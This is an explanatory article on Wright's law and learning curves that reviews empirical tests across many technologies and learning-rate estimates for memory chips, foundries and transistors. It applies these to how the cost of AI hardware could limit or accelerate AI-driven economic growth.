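# Wright's law, the cost of AI hardware and the limits to AI growth

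## Wright's law and the question it raises about AI growth

Wright's law is the empirical rule that the unit cost of a manufactured product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported the pattern in aircraft production in 1936, and economists and forecasters have since applied it to solar panels, batteries and computer chips.

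Wright's law matters for AI because AI runs on a great many chips. If chips get cheaper only slowly, AI may take over economic work only slowly, however good the software becomes. But the same law could also speed up growth, if revenue from AI pays for more chips and the extra production makes chips cheaper still.

### What Wright found

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, a large American aircraft maker. He began studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967). He plotted the cost of each airplane against its place in the production sequence and got a curve that fell steeply and then flattened. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve became a straight line, which means that cost fell by the same percentage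 each time the number of airplanes built doubled. His data were limited to fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other, according to *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's study of wartime bomber production.

The effect was clearest in labour, though Wright found that material and overhead costs fell too. Later studies of aircraft assembly produced a rule of thumb that Hirschmann (1964) explained to business readers in *Profit from the Learning Curve*. The fourth plane takes 80 percent as much direct labour as the second, the eighth takes 80 percent as much as the fourth, and so on. The slope depended on whether people or machines set the pace. The figure was typically 80 percent when three-quarters of the work was assembly by hand, but nearer 90 percent when three-quarters was machine work, which meant that each doubling of output saved only about half as much labour.

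Wright attributed the fall in costs to workers becoming more proficient, set-up time being spread over more planes, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that only the first of these is unambiguously learning. The other two fit economies of scale just as well, in which case costs fall because a factory makes more per month, regardless of how many units it has made before. Wright himself avoided the term "learning curve".

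Boeing's B-17 bomber shows how large the effect can be. In September 1941 the Seattle plant needed 142,837 hours of direct labour for each airframe; by August 1944 it needed 15,316. Mishina fits the standard curve to these records and finds that labour hours fell by 27.9 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. The price the government paid per plane fell by only about 40 percent over the whole production run, partly because materials made up most of a plane's cost and partly because the later planes were better. Labour hours, total cost and selling price can follow quite different curves, and the same problem arises with chips.

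Wright's original claim, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer state it, was a conjecture about a given model of airplane built in a given plant. The broader version came later, largely from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. By 1968 the firm was asserting that all of a product's costs fall by 20 to 30 percent per doubling and that, in words Thompson quotes, "this decline goes on in time without limit". Applying Wright's law to computer chips requires the broader version, because it covers the output of a whole industry whose designs change every year or two. Many products do not follow that version. Bicycles and refrigerators have not become exponentially cheaper as factories made more of them, as Our World in Data's *Learning curves* observes, while solar panels have fallen in price by about 20 percent per doubling for more than four decades. Statistical tests are needed to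 determine which group chips belong to.

### The formula

In symbols, Wright's law is

c = c0 · X^(-b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, c0 is the cost of the first unit, and X is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. The learning exponent b is roughly the percentage by which cost falls when cumulative production rises by 1 percent.

Most people find the exponent b easier to understand as a learning rate, the share by which cost falls when cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in technologies that follow such curves, gives the learning rate as 1 - 2^(-b). Conversely, b equals -log₂(1 - learning rate). Mishina's exponent for the B-17, 0.472, corresponds to a learning rate of 27.9 percent.

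Suppose a unit costs 100 and the learning rate is 20 percent. The unit costs 80 after one doubling of cumulative production, 64 after two, about 51 after three, 41 after four and 33 after five. Each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, so the amount saved shrinks each time.

| Learning rate | Exponent b | Cost after one doubling (start: 100) | Cost after five doublings | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
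|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 95 | 77 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 0.152 | 90 | 59 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 0.322 | 80 | 33 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 0.515 | 70 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 50 | 3 | 1.0 |

The last column matters most for AI. An industry with a learning rate of 10 percent must raise its cumulative production almost a hundredfold to halve its costs, while one with a learning rate of 50 percent only has to double it.

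Engineers often name a curve by the percentage of the cost that remains after each doubling of output, so Hirschmann's "80 percent curve" has a learning rate of 20 percent. The cost c also has two definitions. Wright originally used the average cost of all units made so far, and the US Government Accountability Office still describes this version in its guidance on cost estimates. In GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, if the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each on a 90 percent curve, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Most modern work uses the cost of the latest unit instead. Over a long production run, the two versions have the same slope.

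Cumulative production is also easy to confuse with yearly production. A factory that has made 1,000 units and makes 1,000 more every year doubles its cumulative production in the first year. Its fifth doubling, from 16,000 to 32,000 units, takes sixteen years. Under Wright's law, costs therefore fall more and more slowly if yearly output is steady, and they keep falling at a constant yearly rate only if yearly output keeps growing.

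### Production or the calendar

Moore's law is a better-known rule about chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's work) on a microprocessor doubled about every two years. His observation was about density, but many writers take it to mean that the cost of a transistor falls exponentially with time, as in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*.

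Read this way, Moore's law ties the cost of transistors to time, while Wright's law ties it to cumulative production. If every chip factory closed for two years, transistors would be cheaper when the factories reopened under Moore's law, but would cost the same as before under Wright's. If cumulative production instead rose eightfold in one year, Wright's law with a learning rate of 20 percent would cut the cost by almost half, while under Moore's law the cost would fall by the same proportion as in any other year.

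Real industries seldom run such experiments. The political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become equivalent if production grows exponentially, and growth in AI hardware shows how. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If cumulative production also grew 2.5 times a year, it would double about 1.3 times a year, and a learning rate of 20 percent would then cut costs by about a quarter every year. A chart of cost against time would show that decline, but not whether production had anything to do with it.

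*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) analyzes this statistically. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out fluctuations in yearly production and tends to look exponential even when sales do not. Wright's law may predict better than Moore's law only where the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a lot.

If chip costs fall with production, AI companies' own orders bring prices down, but if costs fall only with time, buying more chips won't speed up the decline.

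### Why AI work needs hardware in proportion

Compute means computing work, or the capacity to do it. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do huge numbers of these operations in parallel; the best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand for them still exceeds supply. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. For example, a chip that costs $30,000 and performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second has a price-performance of about 33 billion operations per second per dollar. Because the measure uses the price the buyer pays, it depends on the seller's profit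 margin as well as the manufacturing cost.

Selling another copy of a word processor takes almost no hardware, but an AI model has to do new computation every time it is used. A language model consists of billions of stored numbers, called parameters, and a chip must do roughly two operations for every parameter in use to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). With 100 billion parameters in use, each token takes about 200 billion operations. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak, could produce about 2,000 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. Producing twice as many tokens takes two chips, or one chip running for twice as long.

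Training, which sets the model's parameters, follows similar arithmetic. The compute used depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of their capacity in use, and the training time. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* puts that share at 30 to 75 percent at best and says there is little room to lengthen training runs, which already last for months. The remaining ways to increase compute are to use faster chips or more of them.

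However, AI work is proportional to hardware only for a given piece of software. Algorithmic efficiency can improve on the same hardware, so that the software needs less compute for a given result. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost for an AI system to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, six times faster than the price of compute. A limit on compute therefore does not automatically limit what AI gets done, and any argument that it does has to account for changes in software.

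### Two limits and a feedback loop

If a company spends the same sum on AI chips every year and compute gets 30 percent cheaper over a year, the sum buys about 43 percent more compute. The company's AI activity can't grow by more than that without better software or a bigger budget. The short-run bound is the claim that the same limit applies to AI as a whole, so that AI activity grows no faster each year than compute gets cheaper.

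AI developers can also get more compute by spending more. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute behind the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months. According to *On AI and Compute*, the researcher Ryan Carey replied that the compute a dollar buys was growing about 4 to 12 times more slowly, and that rising spending made up most of the difference. Carey thought the cost would stop even companies the size of Google and Amazon from keeping up the pace for more than about two and a half years, a period that has long since passed. The combined capacity of all AI chips, a different measure, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

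The long-run bound is the claim that hardware cost limits AI growth once the spending share, the fraction of total economic output spent on AI hardware, stops rising. The share can rise for years if it starts small, but not forever. If it began at half a percent and doubled annually, spending on AI hardware would exceed total economic output within eight years. Once the share levels off, that spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3 percent a year and compute gets 30 percent cheaper each year, the amount of compute bought each year can then grow by at most 47 percent, which is still very fast by ordinary standards.

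*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, presents an early growth model in which computer prices halve every two years whatever anyone does. World output in the model grows 4.3 percent a year without machines that can replace human workers and 45 percent a year with them. At the higher rate, output doubles every 18 months, somewhat faster than computer prices halve. The price decline therefore roughly determines the growth rate in this model, but the exact limit depends on the model's other equations.

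Neither bound accounts for why compute gets cheaper. Under Wright's law, it gets cheaper as more of it is produced. If the learning rate is low, prices hardly fall unless production multiplies many times over, so the limit might be tight.

But the same law also supports the opposing argument. Our World in Data describes a loop for solar panels in which more production lowers the price, and the lower price opens new uses that increase demand for panels. On a fixed budget such a loop soon weakens, because with a learning rate of 20 percent, a doubling of cumulative production lets the same money buy only 25 percent more units. AI chips might escape this limit because a chip running a capable enough AI system, unlike a solar panel, does the work of employees, including, eventually, designing and building chips. Its earnings add to the budget for more chips, which are cheaper because of those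 already made. According to this argument, if AI does most of the economy's work, each doubling of output could take less time than the one before, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

Hanson also tried a variant of the model in which computer prices fall with accumulated experience instead of with time, and general technology improves with experience in the same way. Once machines replace enough human labour in this variant, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate keeps rising.

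## Tests of Wright's law across many technologies

In Hanson's model, whether computer prices fall with time or with experience can determine whether growth settles at a steady rate or keeps accelerating. Researchers can't run experiments on the world's chip factories to find out which is true, but they have used records of output and cost from many industries to test Wright's law against alternatives.

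### A contest between formulas

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They included every series they could find that used the same unit throughout and had at least ten consecutive years of data, so the collection is large but isn't a random sample of products.

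They then compared six formulas by hindcasting. They chose a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to that year, forecast the costs of later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 37,745 forecast errors. A formula that fits past fluctuations too closely does badly on this test.

| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
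| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the year before | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long range |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's and cumulative production | Worst at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well, forecast erratically, and left out of the final ranking |

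The formulas differed only slightly in accuracy. Moore's law did worse, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Errors grew in much the same way for every formula as the forecasts reached further ahead, and a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

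Goddard's formula helps test Thompson's point that Wright's curve may reflect economies of scale. If costs depended only on how much a factory makes per year, Goddard's formula should have given the most accurate forecasts. Its short-range forecasts were less accurate, which suggests that past production has some effect of its own, but the difference was small. Annual output rarely fell much in these industries. Nagy and colleagues note that a fall would have tested the idea better, because annual and cumulative production would then have moved in opposite directions.

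The sample also has a bias toward successful products that no formula can correct, because products that failed in the market rarely leave thirty years of cost data. As the economist William Nordhaus told Scientific American, "History is written only about the victors." This is a reason for caution when forecasters apply an exponent from an established product to a young one, such as a general-purpose robot.

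### How wide the error range is

A single forecast line doesn't show how far off it might be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond calculated error ranges for Moore's law from the records of 53 technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* did the same for Wright's law with 51 technologies.

The usual way to fit Wright's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of cost and cumulative production. This assumes that costs return to the line after a shock. Lafond, Farmer and their co-authors instead tied the change in cost each year to the change in cumulative production:

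change in log c = -b · (change in log X) + random shock

In this version a shock is permanent, so if a shortage raises costs by 10 percent this year, next year's decline starts from the higher level. This version generally did better in statistical checks. For about half of the technologies, the usual method also showed signs of spurious regression, in which two series that both trend over time appear related even if neither affects the other.

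Suppose production grows steadily, and a forecaster uses m yearly changes from the past to look τ years ahead. The expected squared error in log cost is then

σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ comes from future shocks piling up. The term τ²/m comes from having estimated b on limited data, since a small mistake in the slope does more damage the further the line extends. With five past changes, the bracket equals 10 at five years, 30 at ten years and 100 at twenty. The typical error is the square root, so it roughly triples between year five and year twenty.

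With 41 years of data on solar panels and a small correction for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the formula gives a ten-year forecast whose 95 percent range runs from about a third of the central estimate to about three times it. At twenty years, the range widens to a factor of about six either way. Solar panels had larger yearly shocks than most of the 51 technologies, and chips had larger ones still. The same calculation gives a factor of about six for transistors after only ten years, and more than twenty for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Chip costs have fallen so fast that even the pessimistic end of those ranges is a large decline, but a single figure for chip costs a decade ahead leaves out most of the uncertainty.

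The error formula worked reasonably well in hindcasts of up to twenty years. Wright's law again forecast only slightly better than Moore's law, even though the researchers gave it an advantage by supplying the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. An earlier test by Alberth (2008) had found that experience curves were far better than time trends, but the tests on larger samples don't support this.

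### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

The near-tie follows from a short piece of algebra, which is Sahal's observation from 1979 in full. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

X = A · e^(gt)

Put this into Wright's law, c = c0 · X^(-b), and the result is

c = c0 · A^(-b) · e^(-bgt)

If cost follows Wright's law with exponent b and production grows exponentially at rate g, cost falls exponentially with time at rate b·g, which is Moore's law. Conversely, if cost falls exponentially at rate m purely because time passes, and production grows at rate g, then cost plotted against cumulative production fits Wright's law exactly, with exponent m/g, even though production had no effect on cost.

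Solar panels fit this relation closely. Their cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year on the logarithmic scale, and their exponent was 0.380. Multiplying the two gives a yearly price decline of 0.121, the same as the decline measured directly from prices. Nagy and colleagues checked the relation across all 62 technologies and found that the exponents clustered tightly around m/g, the rate of price decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative production.

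An exponent can be misleading. Milk probably got cheaper for reasons that have little to do with how much farmers had already produced, but its exponent would make dairy farming one of the fastest-learning industries in the world. In the records that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* uses, the cost measure for milk fell by about 2 percent a year while cumulative production grew by less than 1 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of about 2.6, or a learning rate of 83 percent. The study corrects for production before the records begin, which pushes the exponent up further because the correction is very large for slow-growing products.

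Swings in production could help tell the laws apart, but cumulative output smooths them out. In an industry growing 10 percent a year, swings in the growth of cumulative output are only about a fifth as large as swings in yearly output. The smoothing is weaker in fast-growing industries, where recent output makes up much of the total. For transistors, swings in the growth of cumulative output were about three-quarters as large as those in yearly output. A boom or slump in AI chips would therefore be a better test of the laws than one in an older industry.

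### Nordhaus's criticism

If production and cost always move together, one may be causing the other in either direction. Cheaper products sell better, so a fall in cost raises production. In *The Perils of the Learning Model* (2014), Nordhaus argued that experience curves mix up this effect with learning and with progress that would have happened anyway. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model in two equations:

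c = c0 · X^(-b) · e^(-at)

Q = D0 · c^(-ε) · e^(dt)

In the first equation, cost falls with cumulative production X, as in Wright's law, and also falls at a rate a for outside reasons such as advances in other industries. In the second, yearly sales Q rise by ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price and also grow at a rate d for reasons such as rising incomes. Price equals cost in the model. The constant D0 sets the starting level of demand.

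Let m be the yearly rate at which cost falls and g the rate at which production grows. The two equations then reduce to m = a + b·g and g = ε·m + d. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will measure the ratio m/g, and solving the pair gives

measured exponent = (a + b·d) / (a·ε + d)

This equals the true exponent b if there is no outside progress (a = 0). Otherwise it is too high, as long as b·ε is below 1. (At 1 or above, cheaper products and rising sales would feed each other without limit, and the model would have no steady growth rate.)

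The error can be very large. Suppose learning has no effect, costs fall 5 percent a year for other reasons, demand grows 5 percent a year independently of price, and each 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1 percent. Production then grows about 10 percent a year. The measured exponent is 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of 29 percent, although the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 10 percent, the measured rate would be 33 percent.

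In ordinary data, adding a time trend to the regression does not reliably separate the effect of cumulative production from that of time, because the two rise almost in parallel. Lafond and colleagues report that when Nordhaus tried it, some exponents changed more than tenfold and many fell far outside any believable range. Nagy's team met the same difficulty when the formula with both variables fitted past data but failed at forecasting.

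There is also some direct evidence that costs can fall without much production. Funk and Magee (2015) observed large improvements in technologies before anyone had much experience making them. Thompson simulated data in which cost depends only on time and random shocks, and showed that a regression will still find a learning effect if buyers respond to price.

### The wartime experiment

Researchers needed a case in which production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost, and the Second World War came close. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the army ordered what its campaigns required. An official review board stated in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production then levelled off and dropped, so it was no longer closely correlated with time.

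Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 cars a month that September and had fallen steeply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling throughout, in a nearly straight line when plotted against the total number built on logarithmic scales. Economies of scale can't explain a decline that continued while monthly output shrank.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of wartime records, some from Ford's archives and a formerly classified government handbook. For each set, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with a product's own cumulative production and how much with a time trend common to all products. The learning rates below are converted from their exponents.

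| Wartime records | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost fall due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs: 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices: seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Learning is real, and a surge in orders appears to bring costs down, which partly answers Nordhaus. But his warning that the effect of learning can be overstated holds up well, since allowing for time cuts the learning rate by more than 40 percent in both sets of cost and price records.

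Experience gets the most credit in the row on labour hours, but that row deserves the least weight in an argument about chips. Most of its series come from aircraft plants, where labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs did in the other records. Some of that fall may be due to new machinery replacing workers. A buyer of chips pays for machinery and materials as well as labour, so the rows on cost and price are more relevant.

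The result for contract prices is fragile, however. With the time trend included, the estimated effect of experience is not statistically significant unless the regression also includes monthly output, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. In the data on labour hours, the effect remains even with separate trends. Different guesses about how much each industry had made before the war also change the results, often increasing the share attributed to time, though Lafond and colleagues could not raise that share above about 70 percent without assumptions they considered implausible.

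Detailed studies of single products have sometimes found less learning. Although the B-17 records fit the standard curve closely, Mishina rejected cumulative production as the cause, because productivity at the Seattle plant stopped improving when production slowed. Thompson found that new capital equipment accounted for most of the gains in building Liberty ships, the mass-produced cargo vessels of the war. The larger wartime sample does not show Mishina's pattern in general, but it can't be used to determine what "experience" consists of, because these regressions count any research or investment that grows along with a product's output as experience.

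It is also hard to apply the results for bombers to chips because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, while chip designs keep changing. It is unclear how much experience carries over from one chip design to the next. Wartime contracts also gave firms little direct reason to cut costs, since the government could renegotiate prices afterwards and keep most of the savings, so learning may be faster where producers keep the savings themselves.

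### Newer estimates

Recent work has mostly looked at clean energy, where governments spend heavily on subsidies on the assumption that costs will fall as producers gain experience. In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimate a learning rate of 7.5 percent for electric-car batteries, after accounting for industry-wide technological progress, economies of scale, the cost of materials and carmakers' own experience in assembling vehicles. Battery costs fell by almost 90 percent between 2010 and 2020. At 7.5 percent per doubling, a decline that large would take about thirty doublings of cumulative production, a billionfold increase, if learning were the only cause. Other factors must therefore have caused most of the decline.

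*Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations* (Bollinger and Gillingham, 2023) examined solar installations in California from 2002 to 2012, accounting for changes in installers' market power. Local learning explained a drop of only about 12 cents per watt in non-hardware costs. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found that subsidies for production and innovation worked better than subsidies for demand in Chinese solar manufacturing. That isn't a direct test of Wright's law, because a city that subsidizes demand may be paying for panels made elsewhere.

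The exponent may not be constant. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues followed technologies from their formative years into accelerating growth. The learning rate rose in 35 of 49 cases, but the yearly pace of cost reduction rose in only about half. When technologies moved on to steady growth, that pace rose in only 6 of 19 cases. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, an earlier study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also reports learning rates that change over time for energy technologies with a history of government deployment programmes.

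One explanation is that in mature industries, costs fall more with each doubling of production, but each doubling takes longer. Sahal's algebra suggests another explanation. If costs fall partly with time, regardless of production, then the measured exponent is partly m/g, where m is the rate of that decline and g is the growth rate of production. The exponent will then rise whenever production growth slows, even if nobody is learning any faster, with milk as the extreme case.

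### What a calendar-driven decline would mean for growth

How much of the fall in cost is due to time and how much to experience matters greatly to a forecast only when production stops growing at its usual pace. Both the bounds on AI growth and the argument for acceleration concern such changes in pace.

Suppose that compute gets 30 percent cheaper each year while cumulative production grows 2.5-fold a year. Time alone could produce that decline, or experience alone, or half of each, and the record of prices up to now would look the same in all three cases. Now let the spending share stop rising, so that spending on AI hardware grows only as fast as the economy, at a rate s. The amount of compute bought grows at the rate of spending plus the rate at which cost falls:

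g = s + a + b·g, which gives g = (s + a) / (1 - b)

With spending growing 3 percent a year, the three cases part ways.

| Cause of the price fall | Learning rate | Yearly price fall if cumulative production grows fivefold a year | Long-run yearly growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 0% | 30% | 47% |
| Half time, half experience | 13% | 39% | 29% |
| Experience only | 24% | 47% | 5% |

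If hardware prices fall only with time, a spending boom can't loosen the short-run bound, but the long-run limit is loose because hardware keeps getting 30 percent cheaper each year after the boom ends. If prices fall only with experience, as in a pure version of Wright's law, a boom loosens the short-run bound by driving prices down faster. This is the best case for acceleration while spending climbs, but the worst case afterwards, because doublings of cumulative production become rare and growth in compute drops almost to the growth rate of the economy.

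The wartime records suggest a roughly even split, which would weaken both conclusions. Chip sales would then have about half the effect on chip prices that a simple experience curve implies, and hardware cost would still allow growth of 29 percent a year once spending levels off.

That last figure depends on the outside progress continuing. A time trend in a regression stands for causes the researcher hasn't measured, and some of those causes cost money. If AI chips have been getting cheaper partly because of research funded by sales of phones and personal computers, that part of the decline would appear as a time trend in the AI data, and it would slow if those industries cut their research.

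## Learning-rate estimates for transistors and memory chips

For many years the chip industry quoted a learning rate of 28 percent, meaning that costs fall 28 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced the figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 US Commerce Department study. The department had compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, using numbers from an investment bank's newsletter, and did not account for anything else that might lower prices.

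Later estimates range from no significant learning to about 50 percent per doubling. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Some followed one type of memory chip for a few years, while others followed every transistor the industry made over several decades.

### Learning within one generation of memory chip

DRAM chips come in generations, each with four times the capacity of the last. A 64K chip stores about 64,000 bits, and its successor, the 256K chip, about 256,000. Irwin and Klenow obtained quarterly prices and shipments for seven generations from 1974 to 1992, covering 32 firms.

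Experience makes a new generation of chips cheaper mainly by reducing defects. As many as 90 percent of the chips may fail at first, but under 10 percent fail once a factory has enough experience. If the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, stays the same, raising the share of working chips from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth. At a learning rate of 20 percent, that takes about ten doublings of cumulative production. Further large savings then need a new generation, since the share of working chips can't exceed 100 percent.

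Chip makers keep their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model each firm chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given, which implies

cost = price · (1 - market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1 percent. "Cost" here means the cost of making one more chip, minus the future savings the firm expects from the experience of making it. By this formula, a monopolist's cost is 44 percent of the price, while the cost of one of ten equal rivals is 94 percent. If nine equal rivals join a monopolist, the price more than halves even if nobody has learned anything, and that drop would look like learning on a simple plot of price against output.

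The learning rates ranged from 10 to 27 percent and averaged 20 percent. A simple plot of price against world output gave similar rates, 16 to 24 percent, because its two main errors tend to offset each other. Price data make shrinking profit margins look like learning, which raises the estimated rate. Using world output assumes that firms learn as much from their rivals' output as from their own, which overstates their experience and lowers the estimated rate.

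Irwin and Klenow estimated how much firms actually learn from each other. Averaged across the generations, their result was

experience = own output + 0.28 · rest of own country's output + 0.32 · other countries' output

A firm therefore learned more than three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip that a rival made, and the rival's location made no clear difference. But rivals together make far more chips than any one firm. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips and its foreign rivals have made 90 million. Its experience is then equivalent to making about 39 million chips itself, with 29 million of that coming from its rivals' production. The firm's costs fall by about 7 percent if it alone doubles its cumulative output, and by the full 20 percent if the whole industry does.

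As in other industries, production and time rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate fell only from 20 to 18 percent, but the rates for some generations changed much more. The rate for the 1M chip dropped from 18 to 1 percent and the rate for the 16M chip from 16 to 7 percent, while the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19 to 32 percent. The data for a single generation probably cover too few years to separate experience from time, since it is hard to believe that firms learned almost nothing from one generation and then learned faster than ever from the next. Gruber had the same problem in 1992, when he found no significant learning for DRAM once he included time and current output.

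### What carries over to the next chip

Irwin and Klenow found that DRAM manufacturers had to start learning roughly from scratch with each new generation of chip. Experience with one generation substantially lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases. Seven firms without experience of the 16K chip successfully entered the market for the 64K chip.

By contrast, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning between generations was "pervasive" for EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its contents without power. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They estimate a learning rate of around 22 percent, using confidential industry data from 2004 to 2019. They find that foundries learn within each manufacturing technology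 and also carry knowledge from one technology to another. Foundries in different countries also learn from each other, and the estimated learning rate is much lower if the model leaves out learning across countries.

The foundry result is more relevant to AI than the DRAM result, because companies such as Nvidia design chips and pay foundries to make them. But Goldberg and colleagues could not observe costs directly and had to estimate them with a model, so the result's agreement with the industry's traditional figure is only moderately reassuring.

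*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate efforts to improve yields (the share of chips that work) and cut costs, rather than to production volume itself. If so, a factory that doubled its output without paying engineers to study its defects would not get the usual 20 percent cost reduction.

### Estimates for the whole industry

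Industry-wide curves combine all generations and measure production in transistors or bits. Nagy and colleagues' data include several series for computer hardware. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an essay on how fast robot factories could multiply, reports that costs in those series halved with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production. That corresponds to exponents of 0.4 to 1 and learning rates of 24 to 50 percent.

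The longest curve, published on the industry website SemiWiki, covers 1954 to 2019. It comes from Walden Rhines, who ran the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. Because companies rarely disclose their costs, Rhines divided the industry's revenue by the number of transistors it made. The curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, and in 2019 revenue per transistor was falling about 32 percent a year.

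Irwin and Klenow also list several older estimates. Webbink, at the Federal Trade Commission, had nine yearly observations for digital chips. Dick had seven for the 1K memory chip and six for the 4K. The economist Kenneth Flamm used one year of quarterly data from the six largest makers of the 1M chip.

| Author | Product | Years | Unit counted | Exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
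| Commerce Department | Integrated circuits | 1964–75 | Chips | 0.47 | 28% |
| Webbink | Digital integrated circuits | 1964–72 | Chips | 0.40 | 24% |
| Dick | 1K DRAM | 1974–80 | Chips of one generation | 0.30 | 19% |
| Dick | 4K DRAM | 1976–81 | Chips of one generation | 0.10 | 7% |
| Flamm | 1M DRAM | 1988–89 | Chips of one generation | 0.64 | 36% |
| Irwin and Klenow | DRAM, 4K to 16M | 1974–92 | Chips of one generation | 0.32 on average | 20% on average (10–27%) |
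| Goldberg and colleagues | Foundry chips | 2004–19 | Output by foundry and technology | 0.36 | About 22% |
| Nagy and colleagues | Computer hardware | At least 10 years each | Varies by series | 0.4–1 | 24–50% |
| Rhines | All transistors | 1954–2019 | Transistors | Not given | Not given |

Among the estimates for single products, Irwin and Klenow's estimate of 20 percent deserves the most weight, because it uses the most data and allows for changes in profit margins. But it may be too high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds less learning in DRAM after accounting for each firm selling several generations at once.

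### Why the unit matters

Chips have become cheaper so quickly partly because the number of transistors has grown so fast. At a learning rate of 30 percent, the cost falls by 30 percent a year if cumulative output doubles every year, but by only 3.5 percent a year if it doubles once a decade.

The learning rate also depends on the choice of unit. *Chapter 2* of a series on the same website (Rhines, 2019) reports that the industry's revenue per square centimetre of silicon stayed roughly constant for 25 years. Over the same period, revenue per transistor fell by more than 30 percent a year. The two trends differ because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors into each square centimetre.

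Suppose the industry's revenue grows 6 percent a year, revenue per transistor falls 32 percent a year, and the number of chips sold grows 9 percent a year. Suppose also that these rates have held long enough for cumulative output to grow as fast as yearly output. Dividing revenue by each unit in turn gives three different learning curves for the same industry.

| Unit | Yearly growth in output | Yearly fall in revenue per unit | Exponent | Learning rate |
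|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 56% | 32% | 0.87 | 45% |
| Chips | 9% | 3% | 0.32 | 20% |
| Silicon area | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

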